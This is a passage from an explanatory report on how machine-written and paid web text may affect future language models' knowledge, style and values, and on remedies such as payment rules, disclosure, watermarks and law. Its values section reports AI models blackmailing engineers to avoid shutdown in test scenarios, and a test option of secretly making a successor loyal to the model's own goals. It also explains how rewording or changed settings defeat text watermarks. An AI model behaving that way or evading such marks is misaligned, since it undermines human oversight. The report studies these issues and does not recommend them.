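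This is fairly good evidence that fluency is a poor guide to accuracy after repeated training, but weaker evidence about how quickly facts disappear. Chance typically moves a score on 100 questions by about five percentage points, and the speed of the decline depended on how the researchers asked. Accuracy in US history collapsed by the sixth round when they put sample questions and answers before each question, but held up until about the eighth when they asked for a short answer. Some of the apparent loss of knowledge may therefore be a lost ability to follow a particular format.

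The subject of the text also mattered. When Keisha and colleagues used only passages related to world religions, accuracy on that subject fell by 0.05 percentage points a round, compared with 0.84 with general passages. Over 14 rounds, the loss was less than one point, compared with nearly 12. A developer building a specialised model could limit the text to one subject in this way, but somebody training on a whole web crawl couldn't.

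These experiments repeat the training many times on the output of a single model, whereas pretraining on a contaminated crawl is one round on text from many models. In that one round, a model could pick up errors much more simply, by learning a false claim from a page. Measuring this effect would require corpora that differ only in whether the machine-written pages contain errors. The main experiments of Kang and colleagues can't measure it, because their loss reflects how well a model predicts text, not whether its own statements are true.

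### Rare knowledge

SYNTH is an example of how synthetic text can leave out knowledge. Models trained on it recall facts from the chosen Wikipedia articles well but, as the developers acknowledge, do much worse than comparable models on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web. A model can learn a passage thoroughly from a hundred questions about it, but those questions add nothing about subjects outside the collection.

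Web text has a similar weakness if the models that write some of it tend to mention the same few things. *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* found less variety in what models wrote than in web search results, although newer models were more varied than older ones. Letting a model look up documents before answering increased the variety. A machine-written article based on several sources may therefore preserve more unusual information than one written from the model's memory.

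Ordinary test scores can miss such losses. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) reports that repeatedly training a model on its own output can reduce its coverage of rare cases while its accuracy looks stable or improves. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) found that demographic bias grew before the usual measures showed a decline. Such results are hard to compare because researchers use different measures and training methods. Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues are therefore developing a common test framework, described in *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*.

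Machine-written text could also push out rare facts by taking up space, even if it contains no errors. *It's All Training* cites 2024 work by Allen-Zhu and Li in which a mix of one part useful data to seven parts junk cut the amount of useful knowledge a model could store by a factor of 20. Mohri and colleagues found that larger models did best on unfiltered text, but both findings can be true. They measured how well a model predicts ordinary text on average, and a fact that appears in one document out of millions hardly affects that average. The factor of 20 can't be applied to today's web, because the estimated machine-written share of the crawl is far lower than seven parts to one.

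### Narrower style

Style is easier to measure, and there is good evidence that models pick it up from their corpora. *Measuring Bias of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Bias Propagation Through Training* (2024) tested whether a classifier could tell apart text from C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb, three corpora filtered from Common Crawl in similar ways. The classifier was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. No single feature distinguished the corpora, and the classifier still did well on text rewritten to remove its formatting.

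Models reproduced the differences between their training corpora. From generated text alone, a classifier identified which of three corpora a model had learned from in 89% of cases. If filtering alone leaves such a recognisable mark, training on a large amount of text from a few popular chatbots very likely does too.

Training on mixed text can make a model's output less varied or merely different, depending on the mixture. Kang and colleagues found that synthetic text used a slightly smaller range of words than Common Crawl, yet mixtures of the two still gave better predictions. Du and colleagues fine-tuned models on the models' own unchecked examples. With 30% synthetic data, a score for output variety fell from 0.72 to 0.58 over three rounds.

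## Can the values of future models change because of this text?

A model's training data affects more than its skills and style. It also affects which side the model takes in an argument and what it does when a goal conflicts with a rule. Researchers call such tendencies the model's values, without implying that it cares about anything. They measure them in several ways:

- Stated preferences are the opinions a model gives when somebody asks for them. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, asked models 550 questions on 11 subjects, such as immigration, and collected five answers to each. GPT-4o judged whether an answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the subject. A model's value on a subject is the average probability of each stance.
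- Choices in test scenarios show which action a model picks, for example accepting a shutdown or evading it.
- Personality scores come from multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, and rate traits such as agreeableness and narcissism.

Post-training can change all of these, so the results for a finished assistant matter more to its users than the results for a model straight from pretraining.

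Machine-written or paid text might affect future models' values through its claims about AI, preferences that outlast post-training, a bias towards whatever attracts attention, or traits that models pass on in unrelated text.

### What the text says about AI

The web contains a lot of text about AI, from stories about murderous computers to research on how models might deceive their developers. A model trained on this text may learn to predict that AI systems will misbehave, and then misbehave when prompted to act as an AI assistant.

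*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. Each was trained on about 550 billion tokens, and their training data differed only in its material about AI. The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model must design its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The second choice counts as misaligned, meaning it would help an AI gain power, deceive people or avoid human control. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

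| Change to the training text | Questions with matching synthetic documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added, on AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added, on AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Language models wrote the added documents as news articles, research papers, stories and so on. There were on average about 2,800 documents of each type for every matching question. The good examples also improved choices on questions that no document had covered, but the bad examples did not make those choices worse. Guessing would give 50%, so even the 51% doesn't show that the model generally prefers to misbehave.

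All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When a prompt also told them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unchanged model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with good examples. The model with bad examples chose it less often than the unchanged one, possibly because a model that has seen a lot of bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. But when the team added bad examples only late in training, some of the resulting models remained more misaligned than the unchanged one after post-training.

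This is the best controlled evidence that pretraining text can affect a model's later choices, but it has limits. The team trained each version only once, the questions were simple choices between two actions, and the post-training data mostly concerned other risks, such as toxic answers.

The result is also hard to apply to paid text, because the synthetic documents described situations much like those in the test, while the article on unblocking a dishwasher says nothing about AI. The 42,000 chatbot accounts that X removed in July 2026 are a closer match, since most of them posted commentary about AI. But it would take about 1.2 billion posts of 50 tokens each to make up 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens, which is 59 billion tokens. It isn't known whether an effect like this depends on the share of such text or on the number of documents. If it depends on the number, far fewer posts might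 be enough.

Anthropic has a similar explanation for the behaviour of models it had released. In fictional test scenarios, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded this or merely failed to prevent it, and they favour the second explanation. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of ordinary chats, so they think that when the model could act by itself, it fell back on what it had learned from pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. In a blunter post on X, quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

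Several results support this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude, as if its safety training applied only to the Claude character. Training on fictional stories about AIs that behave well reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Training on a larger set of stories and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

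These results show that documents can change the behaviour, but not that documents caused it, just as aspirin can relieve a headache that a lack of aspirin didn't cause. To establish the cause, Anthropic would have to pretrain a similar model without the suspect text, and it reports no such test. The researchers mainly suspect science fiction, which is mostly written by people and has little to do with paid posts.

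### Values that come with the base model

Much of post-training relies on a reward model, a language model retrained to score answers by how much people would like them. Developers train it on preference pairs, in which a person or another model has marked one of two answers as better. The assistant then learns to give answers that score highly. If the reward model keeps some preferences from its own pretraining, it could pass them on to the assistant.

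Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma models. They asked variations of the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word or word piece in its vocabulary as an answer. Llama-based models gave relatively high ranks to words about achieving one's own goals, such as "success" and "freedom", while Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

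The difference between Gemma-based and Llama-based models is moderate. On average, five of the ten best-scoring answers for Gemma-based models were about relationships and none were about personal goals. For Llama-based models, an average of 3.7 were about relationships and 2.3 were about personal goals.

Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the pretrained Llama and Gemma models, before any preference training. They then trained their own reward models on both families with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. In tests with different amounts of data, largely removing the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs.

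More data didn't always remove the differences. Reward models built on a third family, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed clearly from the Llama and Gemma ones after 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models differed greatly from each other even after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because that team's method deliberately preserves some of the original model's abilities.

The evidence is weakest on what caused the original difference between Llama and Gemma. They differ in their training text, but also in their design and training methods, and nobody can identify the pages that made one favour freedom and the other love. The study also did not examine machine-written text. Dolezal and colleagues found that machine-written sites are more cheerful and more alike than others, which could conceivably shift such word rankings. Researchers could start by comparing reward models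 built on otherwise similar base models, trained on crawls from before and after 2022, although the crawls would differ in other ways too.

### Posts that attract attention

Paid authors have a reason to write whatever gets views and reactions. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested what happens when a model trains on posts that got many reactions. They used public Twitter posts from 2021 to 2023 and defined junk as posts of fewer than 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total. Their control posts had more than 100 tokens and no reactions. Each set contained about 1.2 million tokens.

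The researchers took four models that had already been through post-training and trained them further, first on these posts and then on 5,000 examples of following instructions. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. The first column is the model trained on the instruction examples but no posts, and the other columns show different shares of junk in the mix. Higher scores are better in the first two rows and for agreeableness.

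| Measure (0 to 100) | No posts | 0% junk | 20% junk | 100% junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, with written reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 57.2 |
| Finding information in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Risk score on harmful requests | 61.4 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 88.8 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 75.0 | 64.3 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 21.8 | 47.0 |
| Machiavellianism | 17.8 | 23.7 | 23.0 | 33.0 |
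| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 75.7 |

The drop in reasoning mostly came from skipping steps. In 84% of the wrong answers after junk training, the model answered without reasoning, which makes sense for a model just trained on thousands of very short texts. But the length of the texts doesn't explain the whole drop. When Xing and colleagues selected posts by popularity alone, the gap in reasoning scores between junk and control was 16.6 points, compared with 10.0 points when they selected by length alone.

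They also defined junk by content, using GPT-4o-mini to pick out posts with superficial topics or attention-seeking language. This junk did less damage. The reasoning score fell from 76.6 to 67.7 when all the posts were junk, and replacing a fifth of them with control posts removed the loss.

The personality results are harder to interpret. The control posts alone raised the psychopathy score from 2.2 to 39.7, about half of the total rise, although nobody had reacted to them. The score also didn't rise steadily with the share of junk, and at 50% junk it was 29.4, lower than with no junk. Other traits improved, with openness and extraversion higher after junk training than before training on any posts. Continuing to train an assistant on raw posts seems to disturb its character, whether or not the posts are popular.

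The team tried to repair the damage with up to 50,000 instruction examples and, separately, with up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web text, and partly succeeded. Even the best results remained 17.3 points below the starting level in reasoning, 9 points below in finding information, and 17.4 points worse on harmful requests. Compared with the losses in the table, they recovered about 3 of the 20 points in reasoning and 14 of the 23 in finding information.

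The study tests engagement, not machine authorship. People presumably wrote most of these posts, many of them before ChatGPT existed or Twitter began paying authors. The study is relevant to paid posting because paid authors aim for the same engagement. A machine-written post that went viral could also have similar effects.

The comparison with real model development is weakest on the order and amount of training. A real developer mixes social media posts with trillions of other tokens, then does extensive post-training. Here the posts came after the original post-training, with nothing else mixed in. The 20% junk column is probably the most useful guide to ordinary corpora, and it is almost identical to the 0% column.

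*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) addresses the separate question of whether pursuing attention changes what models write. El and Zou trained models to win over simulated audiences. In the social media test, two models each wrote a post about the same news article. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different biographies and chose the post each would prefer. El and Zou trained on the winning posts, and in one version also on the audience's comments. They ran similar tests with product advertisements and election messages.

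In the version with comments, Qwen's social media posts won 57.5% of comparisons with the untrained model's posts. The share containing disinformation, by GPT-4o's assessment, rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. In one case, the source article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote that 80 people had died. The paper's summary gives the increase in disinformation as 188.6%, which is correct but sounds more alarming than a rise from 17 to 48 posts per thousand.

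Llama's posts also became slightly more popular, but their disinformation rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. This was the only decrease among the ten cases tested, which covered two models and five kinds of harmful content. The rate rose in the other nine, mostly by small amounts. For example, the share of Llama's advertisements with false claims rose from 2.28% to 2.60%.

Rewarding popularity can make a model's writing less honest, but doesn't always. El and Zou's study relied on a simulated audience, which is an obvious weakness. They tested only the product advertisements on real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 56% of cases. Paid authors seldom retrain a model, but they may select for the same things more slowly by repeating what earned well.

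### Traits passed from model to model

A model can also pass on a trait through text that has no visible connection with that trait. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the researchers then deleted every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format, and trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named cats more often than it had before the training.

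The usual explanation is that the two models start out identical. Making the teacher prefer cats slightly changes its internal numbers, which slightly changes the lists it writes. When a second model with the same starting numbers learns to imitate those lists, its numbers shift in a similar direction, so it also comes to prefer cats. In a model with different internal numbers, the same adjustments would have other effects. This is consistent with the original experiments, which found little or no transfer between different models.

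This greatly limits what could happen on the web. Many different models write its pages, and a new model normally starts pretraining from random weights, so it shares no starting point with any of them.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer even between models that differed in their starting numbers, training text, size or design, though it was far weaker. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of students named the target animal with a higher probability than any student in the control group, and the typical gain was 35 percentage points. With different starting numbers and a different order of training text, only 19% of students did so, and the typical gain was 0.8 points.

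Other results vary:

- *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes training two models on the same million lists, written by a Qwen model that a prompt had told to love cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, and a Llama student in a few percent.
- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.
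- In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student got better at counting letters after training on a more capable teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, didn't improve.

Even between identical models, the effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on lists from a teacher model that favored wolves. The student mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers when training and testing used the same standard opening instruction, but in only about 13% when the test left that instruction out, compared with 9% before training. The effect disappeared when they adjusted all of the model's internal numbers instead of adding a small set of new ones, which takes less computing power. Tang and colleagues did produce the effect by adjusting all the numbers in a small model, so this point is still in dispute.

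Tang and colleagues also found that student models taken from early in pretraining picked up little from number lists, while those taken from later picked up much more. A new model might therefore pick up almost no hidden traits from the text it is trained on first.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* summarises work in which ordinary sentences seem to carry traits between different models better than numbers do. This is the best reason not to dismiss this route, since the web consists mostly of sentences. But the text in these experiments comes from one teacher model with one unusual trait, while on the web the quirks of many models would partly cancel out. A trait that most popular assistants share, such as politeness, would not cancel out, but it is also visible in the text, so a new model could learn it in the ordinary way.

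The risk is greater if a developer trains an existing model further on web text and much of that text came from the same model or a closely related one, because teacher and student would then share a starting point.

### Does this apply to paid posts?

Nobody has shown that ordinary paid text changed the values of a deployed model. To show this, researchers would need evidence that payment gives text a particular slant, that enough of this text enters a training corpus, that a model picks up the slant, and that the slant survives post-training.

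There is some evidence for most of these steps, but it concerns different kinds of text. El and Zou showed that competing for attention can make models write more falsehoods, but they didn't train a new model on the resulting posts. Xing and colleagues trained models on popular posts, but people had written those posts, and the models had already been through post-training. Tice and colleagues found that the effects of training documents survived post-training, but those documents were about how AIs behave, and the researchers had designed them to match most of the test. Combining these results into one argument assumes that what holds for one kind of text also holds for the others.

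The slant might also be good. Most people who write articles with AI use assistants trained to be polite, balanced and harmless, and a new model could learn these habits from their text. Bhatia and colleagues found a similar effect in post-training. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, the share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points. They attribute the neutrality to GPT-3.5, which wrote many of the replies and tended to avoid taking sides.

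The good examples in Tice and colleagues' experiment also came from ordinary language models, and they had a much larger effect than the bad ones. But an assistant largely writes what its user asks for, so a page full of invented school grants is still an example of its author's dishonesty, even in the assistant's polite tone. A neutral or cheerful tone isn't always good either, for instance when a reader needs a plain warning.

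Post-training may also outweigh what a model learned from web pages. In the same experiment, most of the change in neutral answers happened within the first 9% of training. When Bhatia and colleagues trained the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, the share of neutral answers hardly changed, but support for immigration rose by 15 points. So the choice of a single post-training dataset can greatly change a model's stated opinions.

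One study found that later training on preference pairs usually changed models' values little, because the better and worse answers in common datasets express nearly the same values. But one method raised support on climate change by 27 points.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) describes a value that faded. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on roughly 3,000 synthetic documents that presented concern for animals as normal and useful. The model then scored 77% on a test of compassion towards animals, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with a similar message. After both models were trained on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples, they scored 52.2% and 51.7%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Commercial post-training uses far more than 5,000 examples.

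Yet Tice and colleagues found that the effect of their documents lasted through much longer post-training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training may explain the difference, since they added their documents after post-training, while Tice and colleagues began adding theirs during pretraining. The subject of the documents may also matter. If Anthropic's account of the blackmail is right, post-training mostly determines how a model behaves in the situations it covers, and pretraining mostly determines how it behaves elsewhere. Developers probably cover common political questions well in post-training, so values from the web would be most likely to show up in unusual situations, which are also the hardest to test.

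### An experiment that could decide

A convincing experiment would vary payment and authorship separately. Researchers could build four corpora that are identical except for one set of pages:

| | Written by people | Written by models |
|---|---|---|
| **Earns money from views** | Articles with adverts | Articles with adverts |
| **Earns nothing from views** | Articles without adverts or sales | Articles without adverts or sales |

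The pages in all four sets should match in subject, length and date. Otherwise, the resulting models could differ simply because advertising pays for more articles on some subjects, such as kitchens. Pages could be labelled as paid if they contain the adverts or affiliate links that He and Govindan looked for, though this check misses hidden income. The researchers would then post-train all the models in the same way and measure their opinions, choices in scenarios and personality scores before and after post-training. Longer tests, in which a model acts by itself, would be more informative than multiple-choice questions.

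Such tests may miss some differences. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes small artificial tasks in which the researchers controlled how much misaligned data a model saw in pretraining. They then trained the models to behave well, and afterwards to give bad answers to a single task. When that task was hard, models with more misaligned pretraining data were more likely to give bad answers to other tasks too. This spread, measured relative to the change in the trained task, rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. The comparison of paid and unpaid text should therefore end with a similar round of training on bad answers.

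The paper also warns that testing many pretraining mixtures at a realistic scale would take too much computing power to be feasible. Testing four corpora is more manageable. Each model that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. Training three models on each of the four corpora, to allow for chance differences, would take about 240,000 hours, or $480,000 at an assumed $2 an hour, not counting post-training.

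A first test could cost far less. Tice and colleagues also trained a finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them from synthetic documents about AI. After post-training, good examples added this way worked nearly as well as those added from the start, with misaligned choices in 15.2% of cases compared with 13.2%. Researchers could replace the synthetic documents with half a billion tokens of paid, machine-written pages. The 18 sites with invented authors that He and Govindan found would supply most of that, although a wider range of sites would be better. If the paid pages changed the model's values no more than matching unpaid pages did, even at this concentration, similar pages scattered through trillions of tokens would be unlikely to have a large effect.

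## What could reduce the contamination?

Platforms decide what they pay for, the companies behind language models can mark their output, and developers choose which text to collect. Each can act at a different stage between payment and training, but the one who would bear the burden of a measure is often not the one who benefits.

### Refusing to pay for machine-written text

*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined the published rules of 40 popular platforms between April and June 2025. Six restricted payment for AI-generated content, which in this study includes work that AI only partly made. Medium, Reddit and Pixiv, a site for illustrations and fiction, barred such payment outright. Others set conditions. The art site DeviantArt, for example, let people sell AI-made work if they labelled it. *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists further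 limits at YouTube and X, but these target deepfakes and AI-made copies of other creators' work, not ordinary machine-written articles.

Withholding payment is a weak deterrent when text costs almost nothing to produce. Suppose a story would earn 50 cents and the platform catches nine machine-written stories in ten. The author still makes 5 cents per story on average, far more than the fraction of a cent it costs to generate one. Expelling the author is a stronger threat because it also ends the income from every other story. Medium's expulsions are permanent and cannot be appealed.

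There is little evidence on whether such bans work. On Medium, the share of articles flagged as machine-written reached a record high after the ban. The closest thing to an experiment was on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers that bans AI-generated posts. According to Gao and colleagues, the site showed some users a banner reminding them of the ban. Moderators then received fewer reports of AI-generated posts, and the number of answers didn't change significantly. But Stack Overflow doesn't pay for answers, and some users may have disguised their AI use better.

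The main harm from detectors is to honest writers whose work they wrongly flag. If a detector wrongly flags one human-written story in a thousand, and its errors are independent, an honest writer with 200 stories has an 18% chance of being flagged at least once. Medium has people check the detector's results, which should help. But only two of the six platforms describe how they detect violations of their payment rules, and Gao and colleagues found none that offers an appeal.

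### Paying a bonus for scarce work

Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, proposes a payment rule that needs no detector. In this mathematical model, consumers want different versions of the same kind of thing, such as pictures of different breeds of dog playing with a ball. Each author has three choices:

- make one item by hand, in the version the author personally prefers, at a cost c
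- take one item from an AI model at no cost, without control over which version comes out
- make nothing.

An item earns more if its version is scarce:

author's revenue = author's share × (consumers who want this version / items of this version)^α,

where α is between 0 and 1. The platform adds a fixed bonus for every item whose revenue reaches a threshold. An AI model produces some versions too often and others too rarely, so its items mostly land where competition is strong and seldom earn the bonus.

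One of Chaimanowong's simulations sets the author's share at 10%, α at 1/2, the cost of handmade work at 0.10, the threshold at 0.11 and the bonus at 0.15. The example below is a version with 1.21 interested consumers per item. The revenue of the AI items is invented, as is the assumption that one in five of them reaches the threshold.

| | Made by hand | Made with AI (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.11 | 0.10 |
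| Bonus | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Cost | 0.10 | 0 |
| **Profit** | **0.16** | **0.13** |

Without the bonus, handmade work would bring a profit of only 0.01, so the author would use AI. With the bonus, authors keep switching to the scarce handmade version until its revenue falls to the threshold. Some authors will always use AI, so the scheme reduces machine-made content but can't eliminate it.

Chaimanowong also simulated ten periods, training a new AI model each time on whatever the platform then contained. Consumers' tastes clustered around two points. Without a bonus, the content converged on the area between them, and the platform's profit in the last period was 0.705. Lowering the threshold to 0.105 and paying the bonus of 0.15 kept content around both points and raised the profit to 0.801, even after the cost of the bonuses. A platform might therefore adopt such a scheme out of self-interest.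 But in another example, where the AI model matched consumers' tastes more closely, the most profitable policy was to pay no bonus and let everyone use AI.

The result depends on each author making only one item. Someone who used a script to generate 1,000 items, 200 of which reached the threshold, would collect 200 bonuses, so the scheme could subsidise bulk posting unless the platform capped bonuses per account. The model also assumes that authors can't aim AI at scarce versions, but a site owner can search for questions that few pages answer and use AI to answer them.

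A simpler threshold for each post could still be useful. If a platform paid nothing for any post that earned less than 10 cents, the account in the earlier example, whose posts earn 1.5 to 5 cents each, would get nothing however much it posted. Many human authors with small audiences would lose their income too.

### Asking authors to disclose

A platform can also allow machine-written work but require authors to declare it. In *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026) model the author's choice. A handmade item has quality 1 and costs c, while an AI-made item has quality v and costs a fraction δ of c. The platform keeps a share r of the revenue.

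Viewers discount work that carries an AI label, valuing it at f × v. The factor f lies between 0 and 1 and varies by subject. It might be low for a personal essay and high for a table of opening hours. If an author hides the use of AI, the platform detects it with probability β. Viewers then trust the author less, which multiplies the value by a further factor k, and the platform imposes a penalty p. The author's profit is

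- by hand: (1 − r) − c
- with AI, disclosed: (1 − r) × f × v − δc
- with AI, hidden: (1 − r) × [β × (f × k × v − p) + (1 − β) × v] − δc.

Hiding is more profitable than disclosing when

f < [(1 − β)v − βp] / [v(1 − βk)].

The paper's illustrations use β = 0.6 and k = 0.8. If AI-made work is as good as handmade work (v = 1) and there is no penalty, the limit is 0.77. Authors who use AI therefore gain by not disclosing it whenever a label would lower the item's value by more than about 23%. With a detector that is right 95% of the time, the limit falls to 0.21.

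The next table applies these formulas with the paper's β, k, r = 0.3 and c = 0.5. It assumes that AI-made work is as good as handmade work and costs a fifth as much to make. A penalty of 1 would equal the full revenue from a handmade item.

| Share of all items | No disclosure rule | Rule without penalty | Penalty of 0.2 | Penalty of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made by hand | 5% | 6% | 31% | 43% |
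| Made with AI and disclosed | 0% | 23% | 46% | 57% |
| Made with AI and not disclosed | 95% | 71% | 23% | 0% |
| **Made with AI and still unlabelled after detection** | **38%** | **28%** | **9%** | **0%** |

A disclosure rule changes little without a penalty, while a moderate penalty has a large effect. The platform would earn about 15% more with the highest penalty than with no rule, because the rule discourages AI use where viewers dislike it most. But Wu and colleagues find that a disclosure rule always reduces authors' combined profit and is profitable for the platform only while AI's quality and cost savings are both moderate. As AI improves, the most profitable penalty eventually falls to zero and handmade work disappears. Platforms would therefore have the least reason to enforce disclosure when machine-made work is most common.

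This model, too, gives each author a single item. It also assumes that an honest author can clear up a false accusation without losing anything, which few platforms make possible. And it doesn't apply to website owners, because there is no platform to penalize them.

Even an accurate label may not reach the developers who train on the text. The rules that Gao and colleagues studied mostly require disclosure for realistic images and video, and some platforms put the label in a description users must click to open. Software that extracts only the main text of a page would probably drop the label. The platform's owner has the label in its records, so disclosure helps most when the owner trains the model.

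### Watermarks and signed records

A text watermark is part of the wording, so it doesn't depend on the author's honesty. As Raschka explains in *Claude Text Watermarking*, a model usually has several plausible next tokens to choose from. The watermarking software uses a secret key and the last few tokens to give each candidate a random-looking score, then slightly favours those with high scores. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can recompute the scores and check whether the text contains more high-scoring tokens than chance would produce.

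In a simplified version, the key marks half of all candidates as favoured at each step. About 50% of the tokens in an unmarked text are then favoured by chance. Suppose the figure is 60% in marked text. For a text of n tokens, the distance from chance in standard errors is

(0.60 − 0.50) / (0.5 / √n).

A marked 50-token post would typically score 1.4 standard errors above the average for unmarked text, and about one unmarked post in 13 would exceed that by chance. The 1,400-token article on unblocking a dishwasher would score 7.5, which unmarked text almost never reaches. Common Crawl's October release has 2.16 billion pages, so a developer would need a very strict cut-off. A cut-off of six standard errors would wrongly flag about two unmarked pages in the whole crawl, but a marked text would typically need about 900 tokens to reach it. Watermarks are therefore much better suited to articles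 than to posts.

Editing weakens the signal. If it destroys half the pattern in the dishwasher article, the share of favoured tokens falls to 55% and the distance to 3.7 standard errors. A cut-off low enough to catch the edited article would wrongly flag roughly 200,000 pages in the crawl. Rewording the whole text with an unmarked model would probably remove the pattern altogether.

Anthropic introduced such a watermark in August 2026. It uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind, and applies worldwide, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026). Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations*, reports that the watermark survives copying and some editing but may fail on short or factual passages. A factual sentence often has only one correct next word, so the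 software has no alternatives to choose from. Users can't switch the watermark off, but Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that several older models may not carry it reliably if users change the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. A script for bulk publishing could easily change those settings.

Marking text also helps only if someone can detect the mark. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code*, noted in August that the detection tools were still unpublished. A company can use its own key to find its own models' text in a crawl. This would at least help it avoid training a model on text from a closely related one, which is when hidden traits pass most easily. A developer would need access to every company's detector to find all the marked text.

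Another kind of label is a signed record of origin. Under the C2PA standard, software attaches a statement to a file about how it was made and signs it cryptographically, so others can check that nobody has altered the statement. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* reports that Anthropic attaches these records to certain files, such as PNG and JPEG images, while ordinary text output gets only the watermark. The table shows what is likely to happen to each kind of label on its way into a training corpus.

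| Label | After someone pastes the text into a website | After a developer extracts the main text | After another model rewords it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible notice | Stays only if the site owner includes it | Often lost | Probably lost |
| Platform's own tag | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Signed record | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Text watermark | Survives | Mostly survives | Weakened or lost |

Only the watermark has a good chance of surviving an ordinary crawl. A missing watermark doesn't show whether a person or a machine wrote the text, though, because some models don't add one.

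### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act is the main reason for Anthropic's watermark. Article 50 requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form. It separately requires those who use AI to disclose deepfakes and machine-written text on matters of public interest. *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* (Kovalchuk, 2026) lists several exceptions, including minor editorial assistance and text that a person has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for.

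These rules took effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates to 27 July, changed some deadlines. A provisional version from May gave providers until 2 December to mark their output, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026), and BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* reported that the duty began that day. Accounts differ on which systems had the extra time, but both dates have now passed. Violations can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. Text published before the rules applied needs no label.

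The dishwasher article probably needs no visible notice. The law's list of public-interest topics doesn't automatically cover ordinary marketing, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude’s Text*, though it is less clear whether text about consumer safety is covered. The company whose model wrote the article must still mark it. The largest gap is open-weight models, which anybody can download and run privately. Kovalchuk points out that the Act can do almost nothing in practice about a malicious user who modifies one, and the same seems true of a content farm that modifies one to save money.

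China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Content, in force since 1 September 2025, require labels on all AI-generated content in public online spaces. Gao and colleagues describe China as the only country with nationwide rules this strict. They also cite research showing that platforms often fail to label AI-generated content even when it carries a standard record of its origin, so a legal duty to label doesn't guarantee that labels appear.

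### Choosing older or better sources

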